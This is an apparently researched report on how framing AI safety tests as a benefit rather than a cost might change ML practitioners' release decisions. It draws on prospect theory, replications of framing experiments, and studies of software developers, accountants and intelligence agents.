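# Does presenting AI safety work as a benefit rather than a cost change the risks engineers take?

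## The choice engineers face and the ways of describing it

People who build AI systems have to decide how much safety work to do before each release. They can usually estimate how much time and computing power the work will take and how much performance might be lost, but they know much less about the harm it would prevent. Researchers often use the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up to make an AI system behave as intended, and some wonder whether their colleagues would do more safety work if they heard about its benefits instead. Psychologists call such changes in wording framing and have studied their effects since the early 1980s, mostly in people who don't build AI systems.

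In this report, an ML practitioner is anyone who trains, tests or releases machine-learning systems, including managers. A safety measure is any step that lowers the chance of harm from such a system, for example a test, a filter, a delay or a change in training.

Suppose a team expects a new model to earn $20 million in its first quarter. Two more weeks of safety tests would reduce that to $18 million but, in this simplified example, would catch any serious fault. If the team ships now instead, there is a one-in-ten chance that a fault forces the company to withdraw the model and earn nothing. Shipping now therefore earns nine-tenths of $20 million on average, which is the same $18 million the team would earn for certain by testing first.

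The figures are invented, and real teams don't have odds as exact as one in ten, but companies do face the choice. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. Its head of safety systems told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI had already slowed the release of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety testing, according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Two months later Anthropic put off training its latest model by at least six weeks. Ortutay reports that no particular incident prompted the delay (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

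Somebody on the invented team now has to write a memo recommending the tests. Its key sentence could be a cost presentation, which describes the measure by what it takes away:

> Two more weeks of safety tests will cost us $2 million of the $20 million this release should earn.

Or it could be an upside presentation, which describes the same measure by what it yields:

> Two more weeks of safety tests will secure $18 million of the $20 million this release should earn.

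Anyone who knows the figures can derive one sentence from the other by subtraction. Whether the team would still decide differently depends partly on what kind of framing this is.

### Three kinds of framing

By the late 1990s, experiments on positive and negative wording had produced confusing, mixed results. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that researchers were using the word "framing" for three manipulations that worked through different mental processes.

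Risky-choice framing means describing the same sure option and the same gamble as either gains or losses, which affects people's willingness to take a risk. In the gain version of the release decision, testing earns $18 million for certain, while shipping now has a 90% chance of earning $20 million and a 10% chance of earning nothing. In the loss version, testing loses $2 million for certain, while shipping now has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing $20 million. The outcomes are the same in both versions, but the reference point, the state from which a person counts gains and losses, changes from having nothing to having the full $20 million.

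All such experiments are modelled on a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, about a disease expected to kill 600 people. *Framing Effect*, by Brohmer and von Götz, reports that 72% of participants chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over a gamble on saving everyone. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. Prospect theory, the leading explanation of this reversal, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. If the pattern carried over to the release, the upside presentation would favour testing and the cost presentation would favour shipping. It may not carry over, because the gamble in the disease problem failed two times in three, while the team's gamble fails one time in ten.

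In attribute framing, the writer describes a single feature favourably or unfavourably, with no gamble involved, and the description affects how people rate the thing that has the feature. For example, Sher and McKenzie note in *Framing effects and rationality* that people are more likely to accept a medical treatment when told its survival rate is 80% than when told its mortality rate is 20%. The writer of the release memo could likewise say that the model "passed 97% of the safety checks so far" or "failed 3%".

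The effect of positive wording depends on whether it describes the model or the tests, so it does not in itself tend to favour safety. "Passed 97%" makes the model look good, which strengthens the case for shipping it today. A writer who wants engineers to run the tests would have to make the tests look good, for instance by writing that they catch nine in ten serious faults rather than that they miss one in ten.

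Framing effects may also be weaker among people who know the product first-hand. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, notes that the effect of attribute framing shrinks or disappears when people can try a product as well as read about it. That research was on consumers. An engineer who has spent months with a model has somewhat similar first-hand knowledge of it, but perhaps not of a test suite that nobody has run yet.

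Goal framing keeps the recommended action the same and varies which consequences the message describes. A gain-framed message states the benefits of taking a precaution, and a loss-framed message states the harms of not taking it. Levin and colleagues held that this framing affects how persuasive a message is. In the memo, a gain-framed case for the tests might be "If we run the tests, we protect our users from a serious fault", and a loss-framed one might be "If we skip the tests, a serious fault may reach our users".

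The evidence for the three types of framing differs too much for results about one to be used to predict another. Kühberger finds strong and consistent evidence for risky-choice framing. The evidence for attribute framing is thinner but mostly positive. For goal framing, the meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many experiments) report very small effects, most of them statistically insignificant.

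### A cost presentation is not a loss-framed message

"Upside versus cost" is a different contrast from "gain versus loss." When safety work is presented as a cost, the bad outcome follows from taking the safety measure, whereas in a loss-framed message it follows from leaving the measure out. A warning about accidents is therefore a loss-framed argument for safety.

| | Good consequence | Bad consequence |
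|---|---|---|
| **Running the tests** | "The tests will secure $18 million." (upside presentation; also a gain-framed message) | "The tests will cost us $2 million." (cost presentation) |
| **Shipping now** | "We will reach customers two weeks sooner." (a benefit of skipping the tests) | "We could lose the whole $20 million." (loss-framed message) |

To learn whether presenting safety work as a benefit changes decisions, a researcher has to compare the two sentences in the top row, but experiments on safety and health messages usually compare the top left with the bottom right. *Promoting social distancing in a pandemic* (Falco and Zaccagni, 2021) is a typical example. It used eight framed reminders, written for Danish residents in the spring of 2020. Four described whom the reader would protect by staying at home, and four described who might suffer if the reader went out. All eight ended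 with the same advice to stay home as much as possible. None mentioned what the reader would give up by spending a day indoors, so the experiment could not show how people respond when a message puts that first.

The confusion can also do practical harm. A manager who asks for "positive" language about safety and cuts every mention of accidents from a memo has removed one of the arguments for the tests. The manager may well leave in the sentence about the $2 million, since it looks like ordinary budgeting.

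### Rewording and new information

The two memo sentences above contain the same facts, but people who argue for safety work usually add new claims. They say that careful testing wins customers, keeps regulators content, or prevents expensive repairs later. Suppose the memo's author adds, "Two hospital chains have told us they will only buy a model that has been through these tests." If the team then decides to test, it may do so only because it has learned of two possible customers, and not because of the wording.

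Framing researchers distinguish equivalence frames from emphasis frames. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) defines equivalence frames as logically equivalent ways of presenting one aspect of an issue, such as two-thirds winning and one-third losing. It defines emphasis frames as directing attention to different aspects, such as the moral and the economic consequences of a policy. This report counts only rewordings of identical facts as framing in the strict sense, which is narrower than common usage. Brugman reports that about nine in ten of the frames in experiments on political communication were emphasis frames.

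We can check two sentences in the release memo by asking whether a reader who accepts one could work out the other from it. Given the set-up, "cost $2 million of $20 million" and "secure $18 million of $20 million" pass. The sentence about the hospitals fails because it can't be calculated from the release figures. A memo that lists both the lost revenue and the hospitals, and changes only which one goes in the opening line, changes the emphasis and falls somewhere between passing and failing.

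Whether an upside presentation rewords the same facts or adds a new one affects how we should judge its success. On the usual view, a rational person's choice should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions she reads, a principle decision theorists call description invariance. Engineers who change their minds because of a pure rewording are then making a sort of error, even if they end up testing more. It is reasonable for them to change their minds when they learn a relevant new fact, provided it is true. But if the memo says the hospitals will sign and they never do, the team has a reason to discount the next such memo. Events can't disprove a rewording in the same way, because it only restates a known figure by subtraction.

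Sher and McKenzie complicate this picture. A reader never receives a bare fact, they point out. She receives a sentence that somebody chose to write, and the choice may itself be evidence. Let C be some condition that matters to the decision, and let A and B be the two available wordings. If speakers are more likely to choose A when C holds than when it does not, then by Bayes' rule a listener who hears A should give C a higher probability than one who hears B:

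P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C) implies P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

Suppose, for example, that half of all team leads privately believe the extra tests are worth the delay. Believers write the upside sentence 80% of the time, and doubters write it 30% of the time. In 100 memos, believers then write 40 upside sentences and doubters write 15, so the chance that someone who writes an upside sentence believes in the tests is 40 in 55, or 73%. For a cost sentence, the chance is 10 in 45, or 22%. If the reader trusts the writer's judgement, it is sensible to lean towards the tests after reading the upside sentence.

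Sher and McKenzie find strong evidence that this kind of leakage occurs in attribute framing, but are more tentative about risky choices. Their formula also implies that if a company tells every team lead to describe safety work by its benefits, readers can no longer infer anything from the description, because leads who believe in the work and leads who doubt it write the same sentence. Any part of the effect that came from leaked information should then fade as readers realize this.

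### What would count as an answer

Researchers can measure a memo's effect in several ways, some of which provide much stronger evidence than others. The weakest is to ask about the reader's attitudes, such as how valuable she thinks the extra tests are. Asking about her intentions, such as whether she would push for extra tests on her next release, is better. A hypothetical choice, like the disease problem, is better still because the reader sees the consequences of both options and must pick one. But nobody loses revenue or a weekend by choosing wrongly on a questionnaire, so the best evidence is a team's real decision about whether to delay a launch.

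Positive wording can greatly improve people's attitudes while barely changing their intentions. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food, in which Dolgopolova and colleagues found that positive wording improved attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations, a large effect by the conventions of psychology. The effect on intentions was only 0.05.

Intentions, in turn, are an uncertain guide to behaviour. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies of physical exercise and found a correlation of 0.41 between what people intended and what they did, so intentions accounted for about a sixth of the variation in behaviour. Experiments that change people's intentions are closer to this report's question. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong* cites a review of 47 such experiments,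 in which a medium-to-large change in intention led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

In the Danish trial, Falco and Zaccagni asked people whether they planned to stay at home the next day, and later asked whether they had gone out. Reminders that stressed the consequences for the reader or the reader's family raised intentions to stay in. Reported behaviour did not change significantly, except among people in poor health, and 42% of those who had planned to stay in went out anyway. The gap between intentions and behaviour might be narrower for ML practitioners, because a plan to stay at home is private, while colleagues see a release decision and somebody usually has to sign it off. A study of Danish households can't show whether that is so.

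Framing can affect behaviour more than attitudes. In *Effects of Message Framing on Cancer Prevention and Detection Behaviors*, a meta-analysis of 24 studies, Ainiwaer and colleagues (2021) found no significant difference between gain-framed and loss-framed messages in attitudes or intentions. Loss-framed messages did lead more people to go for screening, though this advantage faded with time. So neither a null nor a positive result on a questionnaire is conclusive evidence about behaviour.

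With AI releases, the person who reads the memo may not be the person who decides. At OpenAI, researchers voiced the concerns and the company then held the model back. A wording could persuade every engineer on a team and still change nothing if an executive had already promised customers a release date. The most convincing test would be for a lab to randomly assign the wording of such memos over many releases and count how often the teams ran the extra tests.

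## How gain and loss descriptions change choices under risk

Prospect theory's formulas predict that the effect of the description depends heavily on how likely the gamble is to fail, and the gamble in the release memo fails much less often than the one in the disease problem. When failure is about as likely as not, the theory predicts that a team will skip its tests if the outcomes are described as losses and run them if the outcomes are described as gains. When failure is rare and the team takes the stated odds seriously, the theory predicts that it will run the tests under either description.

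### The disease problem and prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave the disease problem to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia in short classroom questionnaires. The sure programme would save 200 of 600 people. The gamble had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. Of the 152 students who read about lives saved, 72% chose the sure programme, compared with 22% of the 155 who read about deaths. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

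The explanation comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979), which criticizes expected utility theory, the standard account in which people weight how much they value each outcome by its probability. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised prospect theory and estimated its parameters.

On this theory a person who faces a risky choice first settles on a reference point. She then gives each gain or loss from that point a subjective value v:

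> v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x
>
> v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional week or dollar counts slightly less than the one before, so losing four weeks is only 1.84 times as bad as losing two. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion.

She also replaces each stated probability p with a decision weight w:

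> w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

Here c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The formula overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones, but it gives a certain outcome its full weight of 1.

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Finally, she multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results for each option, and picks the option with the higher total. (The 1992 version uses a more complex rule for gambles with several different gains or losses, but none of the gambles here has more than one of each.) In the disease problem, this calculation makes a one-third chance of saving 600 people worth 88% as much as saving 200 for certain, so people should prefer the sure programme. It makes a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths 81% as bad as 400 certain deaths,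 so they should prefer to gamble.

These parameters come from a small experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory choose between gambles and sure sums of money over three one-hour sessions. From these choices, they worked out the sure sum each student considered equivalent to each gamble. For the median student, a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a certain loss of $8, which is more than the average loss of $5. A 50% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a certain loss of $42, which is less than the average loss of $50. The median student would therefore pay more than the average loss to avoid the 5% risk, but not as much as the average loss to avoid the 50% risk.

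### Two release decisions

In Case 1, a hypothetical team can run safety tests that take two weeks and catch every serious fault. If the team skips them, there is a 50% chance that a fault turns up after release and takes four weeks to repair. The expected delay is two weeks either way.

If the team counts delays as losses from the earliest possible finish, the two weeks of testing have a value of −2.25 × 2^0.88, or −4.1. Skipping the tests risks a four-week delay, which has a value of −7.6. Multiplying that by 0.45, the weight for an even chance, gives −3.5. The team skips the tests because this is the smaller loss.

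Now suppose the memo describes each outcome as weeks saved from the worst case, a four-week delay. Running the tests saves two weeks for certain, which is worth 2^0.88, or 1.8. Skipping them gives an even chance of saving four weeks, which is worth 4^0.88 × 0.42, or 1.4, so the team runs the tests.

In Case 2, the failure is rarer and more serious. The tests still take two weeks, but skipping them carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 weeks. The expected delay is again two weeks for both options.

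| | Value of testing | Value of skipping | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1, losses** | −4.1 | −3.5 | Skip |
| **Case 1, gains** | 1.8 | 1.4 | Test |
| **Case 2, losses** | −4.1 | −5.3 | Test |
| **Case 2, gains** | 12.7 | 9.9 | Test |

The reversal disappears in Case 2. The value function still makes gambling more attractive when the team thinks in losses, since 20 weeks of delay feel less than ten times as bad as two. But the formula also gives the 10% chance of failure a weight of 17%, which more than cancels that effect.

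Case 2 is the same decision as the one in the release memo, with weeks in place of millions of dollars. The memo can describe testing as giving up $2 million or as securing $18 million, and shipping now carries a one-in-ten chance of losing $20 million. The theory predicts that readers who believe these odds will approve the tests whichever description the memo uses.

Loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, does not affect these results. When both options are losses, the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both values and cancels. In Case 1, the team would still skip the tests if the factor were 1 or 5.

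The factor of 2.25 by which losses outweigh equal gains matters when a gamble could leave the team either above or below its reference point. Suppose that in Case 1 the schedule already includes the two weeks of tests, and everyone has come to think of that schedule as normal. Running the tests then has a value of zero. Skipping them offers an even chance of finishing two weeks early or two weeks late, which has a value of 0.42 × 1.8 − 0.45 × 4.1, or about −1.1, so the team runs the tests. Without the factor of 2.25, the gamble would have a value of −0.06, almost the same as running the tests.

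Whether a team sees testing as a gain or a loss depends heavily on which outcome it treats as normal, and a memo has limited control over that. Participants in the disease problem knew only what the questionnaire told them, but a product team already has a launch date. Someone who writes "compared with a four-week delay, testing saves two weeks" is asking colleagues to ignore that date and compare against a delay that hasn't happened. They may well understand the sentence and still think of the tests as two weeks lost.

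Tversky and Kahneman (1981) noted that the reference point is usually a state a person has adapted to, though social norms, expectations and aspirations can also set it. *Choice in politics* (Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken, 2015) gives the example of a politician who campaigns on cutting unemployment from 10% to 8%. The politician may start to see the current 10% as a loss and take more risk to escape it.

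Habit can also produce a framing effect, without any verbal description. In an experiment described in Kühberger's review, Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then gave them a choice between a sure four pellets and an even chance of two or six. The birds' choices showed a framing effect comparable to the one seen in humans.

### Rare failures and the odds people learn from experience

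The prediction for Case 2 depends on people overweighting a one-in-ten chance, which they don't always do. Tversky and Kahneman found that their formula fitted well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. The table below recalculates Case 2 for three attitudes to the failure.

| How the team treats the 10% chance of failure | Loss description | Gain description |
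|---|---|---|
| Overweights it, as in the 1992 formula | Test (−4.1 against −5.3) | Test (12.7 against 9.9) |
| Takes it at face value | Skip (−4.1 against −3.1) | Test, narrowly (12.7 against 12.6) |
| Ignores it | Skip (−4.1 against 0) | Skip (12.7 against 14.0) |

The description changes the decision only in the middle row. If the weights on success and failure add up to one, this happens when the team gives failure a weight between about 9% and 13%. Above that range, the team runs the tests under either description. Below it, the team skips them even when the memo describes them as a gain, because it expects to save all 20 weeks without them. Describing the tests as a gain is therefore little use with colleagues who think a serious failure won't happen to them, unless they first have a reason to believe it could.

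In experiments where people learn the odds by trying the options repeatedly, they tend to act as if rare outcomes were even rarer than they are. Psychologists call the difference between these choices and choices based on written odds the description–experience gap. ML practitioners may often be in the same position as people who learn by trying, since they seldom see the odds of a failed release written down and instead estimate them from the releases they have seen.

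Part of the reason is that people often see too few outcomes to encounter a rare failure. If one release in ten fails, 59% of engineers who have watched five independent releases have never seen a failure, nor have 35% of those who have watched ten. People also give more weight to recent events, which usually don't include a rare failure. Doctors and patients may disagree about vaccines for similar reasons. A patient who reads about a rare side effect may give it too much weight, while a doctor who has vaccinated thousands of people has seen how seldom it happens.

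This would make experienced engineers less willing to guard against rare faults than newcomers who have just read the risk report. But this is an inference from laboratory gambles, and most engineers know a risk through both reading and experience. Researchers have struggled to build a version of the disease problem in which people learn the odds by experience, so it is hard to say how much the wording affects people who learn them that way.

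The two cases are also unrealistic because no test suite catches everything, so tests usually reduce the chance of a failure without eliminating it. Under the 1992 formula, cutting the chance of a loss from 10% to 5% lowers its weight only from 0.17 to 0.11. The team has halved the risk but feels as if it has cut it by about a third. Removing the remaining 5% chance would feel like a much bigger improvement.

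Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in 1981 that protection is more attractive when people can see it as eliminating a particular danger. They cite an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine more when told it gave full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than when told it worked in half of all cases. A safety team could do the same by writing "these tests rule out leaks of customer data" instead of "these tests halve the risk of a serious fault". Both sentences might be true, but the first could make readers feel safer than they are, as Tversky and Kahneman said of insurance that covers only some hazards.

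### Replications

The framing effect in the disease problem is real, but smaller than the original percentages suggest. In 1981 the two descriptions produced a difference of 50 percentage points. Kühberger reports that across more than 40 studies with similar problems, 63% chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a difference of 22 points. Judging from these studies, about one reader in five might choose differently if a team lead changed only the description.

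There is little sign that selective publication has produced the effect. Steiger and Kühberger corrected for it in 2018 and found a medium-sized average effect of 0.52 standard deviations. Many Labs, a project in which several laboratories ran the same experiments and counted every result, found 0.60. A survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic gave a similar figure.

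Kühberger also describes experiments in which DeKay and colleagues varied the subject, the amounts at stake and the odds. The framing effect averaged about 26 points and appeared under almost all the variations. It was smaller at extreme odds, such as 1% or 99%, than at moderate ones, and a later replication confirmed this. The pattern roughly agrees with the contrast between Case 1 and Case 2. The evidence only partly supports the 1992 version of the theory, which predicts that the effect should reverse at low probabilities, because the studies that Kühberger pooled did not show a reversal.

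In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of the 20 choices between money gambles from the 1979 prospect theory paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries. Twelve of the 13 comparisons on which Kahneman and Tversky had based their argument came out in the same direction, though most effects were weaker than in 1979.

The least reliable result was the reflection effect, people's tendency to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. It replicated in 73% of the tests across countries, while the five other effects replicated in every country. This is a problem for Case 1, where the predicted switch depends on the reflection effect. In the comparison that failed, participants split about evenly between the two options for both gains and losses, so there was no preference to reverse. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore don't regard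 the failure as evidence against the effect, but it does suggest that the effect depends on the sums and odds involved.

Most of these experiments used hypothetical payoffs. In 2002, Kühberger and colleagues compared real with hypothetical payoffs and found the usual framing effect with both, but only for larger sums. With smaller sums, people gambled under either description. Even the larger sums were tiny compared with the cost of a delayed model release.

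### Do the two descriptions really mean the same?

Some researchers think participants in the disease problem read the two versions as describing different outcomes. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, since some of the others might survive anyway. "400 people will die" could likewise mean at least 400. On these readings, the sure programme is better on average than the gamble in the version about lives saved and worse in the version about deaths, so people who switch are choosing sensibly.

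The same could easily happen with a release memo. Engineers know that schedules slip, so they may read "the tests will delay the release by two weeks" as "by two weeks or more".

*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reviews attempts to remove ambiguity from the option descriptions, such as adding the word "exactly" or training participants to fill in the missing half of each option. DeKay concludes that describing one option more ambiguously than the other may be enough to produce a framing effect but does not seem to be necessary.

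A related objection is that the questionnaire describes the sure programme incompletely. The gain version mentions the 200 people who live but not the 400 who die, while it gives both the good and the bad result of the gamble. According to fuzzy-trace theory, a rival account, people reduce the options to their gist. "Some people will be saved" sounds better than "some people will be saved or nobody will", and "some people will die" sounds worse than "some people will die or nobody will". This would explain the framing effect without a curved value function. In experiments that support this account, the effect vanished once the sure option mentioned both the people saved and the people who would die. It reversed when the sure option consisted only of a negation, so that the gain version read "400 people will not be saved" and the loss version "200 people will not die". Prospect theory has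 no rule for handling such sentences.

DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly from Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tried to separate the effect of gain or loss wording from the effect of what the descriptions mention or leave out. They wrote nine gain versions and nine loss versions of the options and compared them in all 81 pairings. What the descriptions mentioned or left out explained much of the variation in people's choices, but a considerable framing effect remained. Surprisingly, it remained even when both options were fully described, though only 97 people saw those versions.

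DeKay therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults. They were better educated and slightly younger than the national population but otherwise resembled it. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and the sure option was no longer always shown first. This time 477 people saw the complete descriptions, and DeKay again found a framing effect among them.

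The objection is therefore partly right. Incomplete sentences exaggerate the effect, but they don't create all of it. A memo that states both the cost and the benefit, such as "testing means two weeks of delay and avoids a possible four", would be fairer, and its wording should sway readers less.

Researchers also dispute the size of loss aversion. The figure of 2.25 is the median for 25 students. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues that found an average of 1.96 across more than 600 estimates published between 1992 and 2017. Garge (2020) compared nine theories of framing on a new set of choices and found none of them very accurate. Prospect theory did slightly better without loss aversion or without probability weights. The size of loss aversion makes no difference in the two release cases, because it cancels out. It would affect the team that has already scheduled the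 tests, but even a factor of 1.5 would leave that team clearly in favour of testing. Doubts about the probability weights are more serious, because the prediction for Case 2 depends on those weights.

People also differ in how they choose. Huizenga and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Models of Differential Framing Effects in Decision Making Under Risk*, fitted several theories to individual participants and found that a hybrid theory described the majority best. A sizable minority followed fuzzy-trace theory or the 1992 version of prospect theory. The values calculated for the two cases are therefore best used to predict which way a group will lean, and can't be used to predict what a particular engineer will do.

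Expertise does not reliably prevent framing from affecting people's choices, though none of the scenarios in the studies below concerned software. Kuehnhanss and colleagues gave students and professionals three hypothetical decisions about economic policy. When the outcomes were gains, a clear majority chose the sure option. When they were losses, participants showed no overall preference in two scenarios and a weak preference for the gamble in the third. Neither education nor work experience consistently changed these results. Other experiments gave financial advisers at a trade union, local government leaders and hospital leaders problems adapted to their own work. Framing affected their choices too, and they took similar risks whether choosing for themselves or for somebody else.

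## Framing experiments with software engineers and other technical experts

Software developers take more risks with a late project when they read about the delay that remains than when they read about the time they could save. Graf-Vlachy (2023) found this in *The Risk-Taking Software Engineer* by adapting the disease problem to a project deadline. The effect was about average in size compared with other framing experiments, though most of the developers chose the cautious option under either wording. Accountants and intelligence agents are also susceptible to framing, so technical training seems to offer little protection. The evidence on ML practitioners is less direct because it comes from surveys about the future of AI, not from decisions about safety.

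### Developers and a late project

Each of the 124 developers imagined a project that would miss its deadline by six weeks because the team had implemented some requirements incorrectly. The team could drop non-essential features, which would certainly help a little, or simplify the software's architecture, which might solve the whole problem or might cause performance problems and save no time. Graf-Vlachy randomly assigned each developer to one of two descriptions.

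| | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Drop features** | Recover two weeks | Finish four weeks late |
| **Simplify the architecture** | 1/3 chance of recovering all six weeks, 2/3 chance of recovering none | 1/3 chance of finishing on time, 2/3 chance of finishing six weeks late |
| **Developers who took the gamble** | 7 of 63 (11%) | 19 of 61 (31%) |

If the wording had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about six times in a thousand (p = 0.006).

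The sure fix recovers a third of the lost time, just as the sure programme in the disease problem saves a third of the people, so prospect theory predicts that the typical developer will switch to the gamble under the loss wording. The developers moved in that direction, but 69% of those who read about delays still chose the sure fix. Graf-Vlachy concludes that software engineers are highly averse to risk. Their choices may also reflect differences between the two remedies besides the odds. Many developers would happily drop a feature nobody needs but would distrust a hurried change to the architecture, even if they were assured it would work.

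Two features of the scenario limit how well it applies to releasing AI models. The gamble is far more likely to fail than the one in the release memo, so the experiment is better evidence about teams already in trouble and hoping to recover than about teams whose model will probably be fine. The gain wording also mentions the two weeks recovered but leaves out the four weeks still lost. Judging from DeKay's experiments, a version that gave both figures would probably have produced a smaller effect.

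Graf-Vlachy recruited the developers from 29 open-source projects run by the Apache Software Foundation. The invitation promised a $2 donation to the World Food Programme for each completed survey. It reached 1,390 people, and 8.9% of them completed the survey. The low response rate makes it hard to say how cautious developers are in general, but it is less of a problem for comparing the two wordings, because participants were randomly assigned to them.

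Personality did not clearly explain who gambled. The developers completed a ten-item questionnaire on five broad traits, and more conscientious developers at first appeared to gamble less (p = 0.025). But testing five traits makes a false positive more likely, and no trait was significant after correcting for this. Programming experience made no significant difference either. Graf-Vlachy acknowledges that a sample of 124 could easily miss a modest effect of personality.

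Leinonen and Denny (2024), in *Sometimes You Just Gotta Risk It for the Biscuit*, repeated the experiment with 853 first-year programming students in New Zealand. The students imagined they would hand in a project six days late and lose 10% of the marks for each day. They could start from scratch and recover two days for certain, or modify their existing code for a one-in-three chance of recovering all six. Of the 381 students who read the options described as days recovered, 190 (50%) took the gamble, compared with 290 (61%) of the 472 who read them described as days late.

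The wording therefore made a difference of 12 percentage points among the students and 20 among the developers. There were so few developers that the 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from about 6 to 34 points, which includes the students' 12. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that wording affects hypothetical programming decisions, but they don't show that professionals are more susceptible than students.

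The groups differed much more in how often they gambled. Over both wordings, 56% of the students took the gamble, compared with 21% of the developers. Leinonen and Denny suggest that students have less to lose, since a late assignment can't cost them a job or harm customers. The sure options also differed. The developers only had to give up some optional features, while the students had to throw away all their work, and one student wrote that they would not have the "mental fortitude" to do so. Engineers might similarly resist a safety test that means redoing work, even if it delays a release no longer than an easier test would.

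The students' explanations also suggest that some of them used their own reference points. One worked out that a guaranteed 40% penalty would leave enough marks to pass the project, while a 60% penalty would not. Neither version of the question included the pass mark. Similarly, an engineering team may care less about whether a memo is written in terms of weeks lost or weeks saved than about whether the model will be ready for a particular customer.

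### Cost, revenue and the manager's view of a project

Graf-Vlachy describes an earlier experiment that comes closer to comparing costs with benefits. Students choosing requirements for a software product took more risks when the requirements were worded in terms of cost than when they were worded in terms of revenue. This fits the prediction that presenting options as costs makes a gamble more attractive. But a feature's revenue normally can't be worked out from its cost, or the reverse, so the students may have been responding to different information as well as different wording.

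A positive description can also have the opposite effect if it describes the project rather than the safety work. For *Engagement in Risk Management Practices in Software Development Projects*, Mosa interviewed 26 IT project managers about how they saw their projects and dealt with risks. Managers who saw a project positively tended to spend less on risk management and document it less thoroughly, while those who saw a project negatively tended to do more.

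This is the same risk as with the memo's "passed 97% of the safety checks", which is praise for the model, not the tests. But the interviews can't show that a manager's outlook caused the lighter risk management, and some of the projects may have been safer.

Developers may be cautious about rare failures even when the gamble is better on average. In *Analyzing the Decision Criteria of Software Developers Based on Prospect Theory*, Kina, Tsunoda and colleagues asked 20 open-source developers to choose between programming tools. One tool always saved two hours. Another had a 90% chance of saving six hours and a 10% chance of adding four, for an average saving of five hours. Thirteen of the 20 chose the sure two hours, and the answers were much the same when the developers imagined they were managers choosing a tool for a programmer.

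A split of 13 to 7 could easily be chance, and Kina and colleagues did not compare gain and loss wordings. But the odds of failure are the same as in the release memo, and these developers had a median of 20 years' experience. If the preference is real, experienced developers take a one-in-ten risk seriously when it is stated in writing, though they might act differently if they had to judge it from past releases.

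### Accountants, intelligence agents and security professionals

Accountants work with numbers and are trained in theories of rational choice, so one might expect them to notice when two descriptions are equivalent. *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) compared 259 certified public accountants with 648 college students. Each person made one choice about a disease and one about a business, one worded as gains and the other as losses. The instructions stressed that every number was exact, so the results are less likely to come from people reading "200 saved" as "at least 200 saved".

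| Group | Gamble, gain wording | Gamble, loss wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers (Graf-Vlachy) | 11% | 31% | 20 points |
| Programming students (Leinonen and Denny) | 50% | 61% | 12 points |
| Accountants (Reyna and colleagues) | 42% | 78% | 36 points |
| College students (Reyna and colleagues) | 30% | 65% | 35 points |
| Average of more than 40 studies (Kühberger) | 37% | 59% | 22 points |

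The accountants were as susceptible to framing as the students. Wording had a somewhat smaller effect on the business problem than on the disease problem, but this was true of both groups, so the accountants' professional knowledge gave them no special advantage. Careful thinking didn't help much either. Reyna and colleagues gave everyone three puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. People who solved all three still showed a clear framing effect, and among the students the effect grew as scores rose.

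Intelligence agents may be even more susceptible to framing than students. *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* reports an experiment in which agents, students and other adults answered 30 risky-choice problems in gain and loss versions. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The other adults were generally about as biased as the students, or slightly more so.

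One explanation comes from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people reduce options to their gist. Experts become good at extracting the gist, and "some delay for certain" sounds different from "some time saved for certain" even to someone who can calculate that the two are equivalent. If this is right, an experienced release manager may be no harder to sway than a new recruit. This doesn't mean experts are always more susceptible to framing, since the accountants and the students they were compared with differed by only one point.

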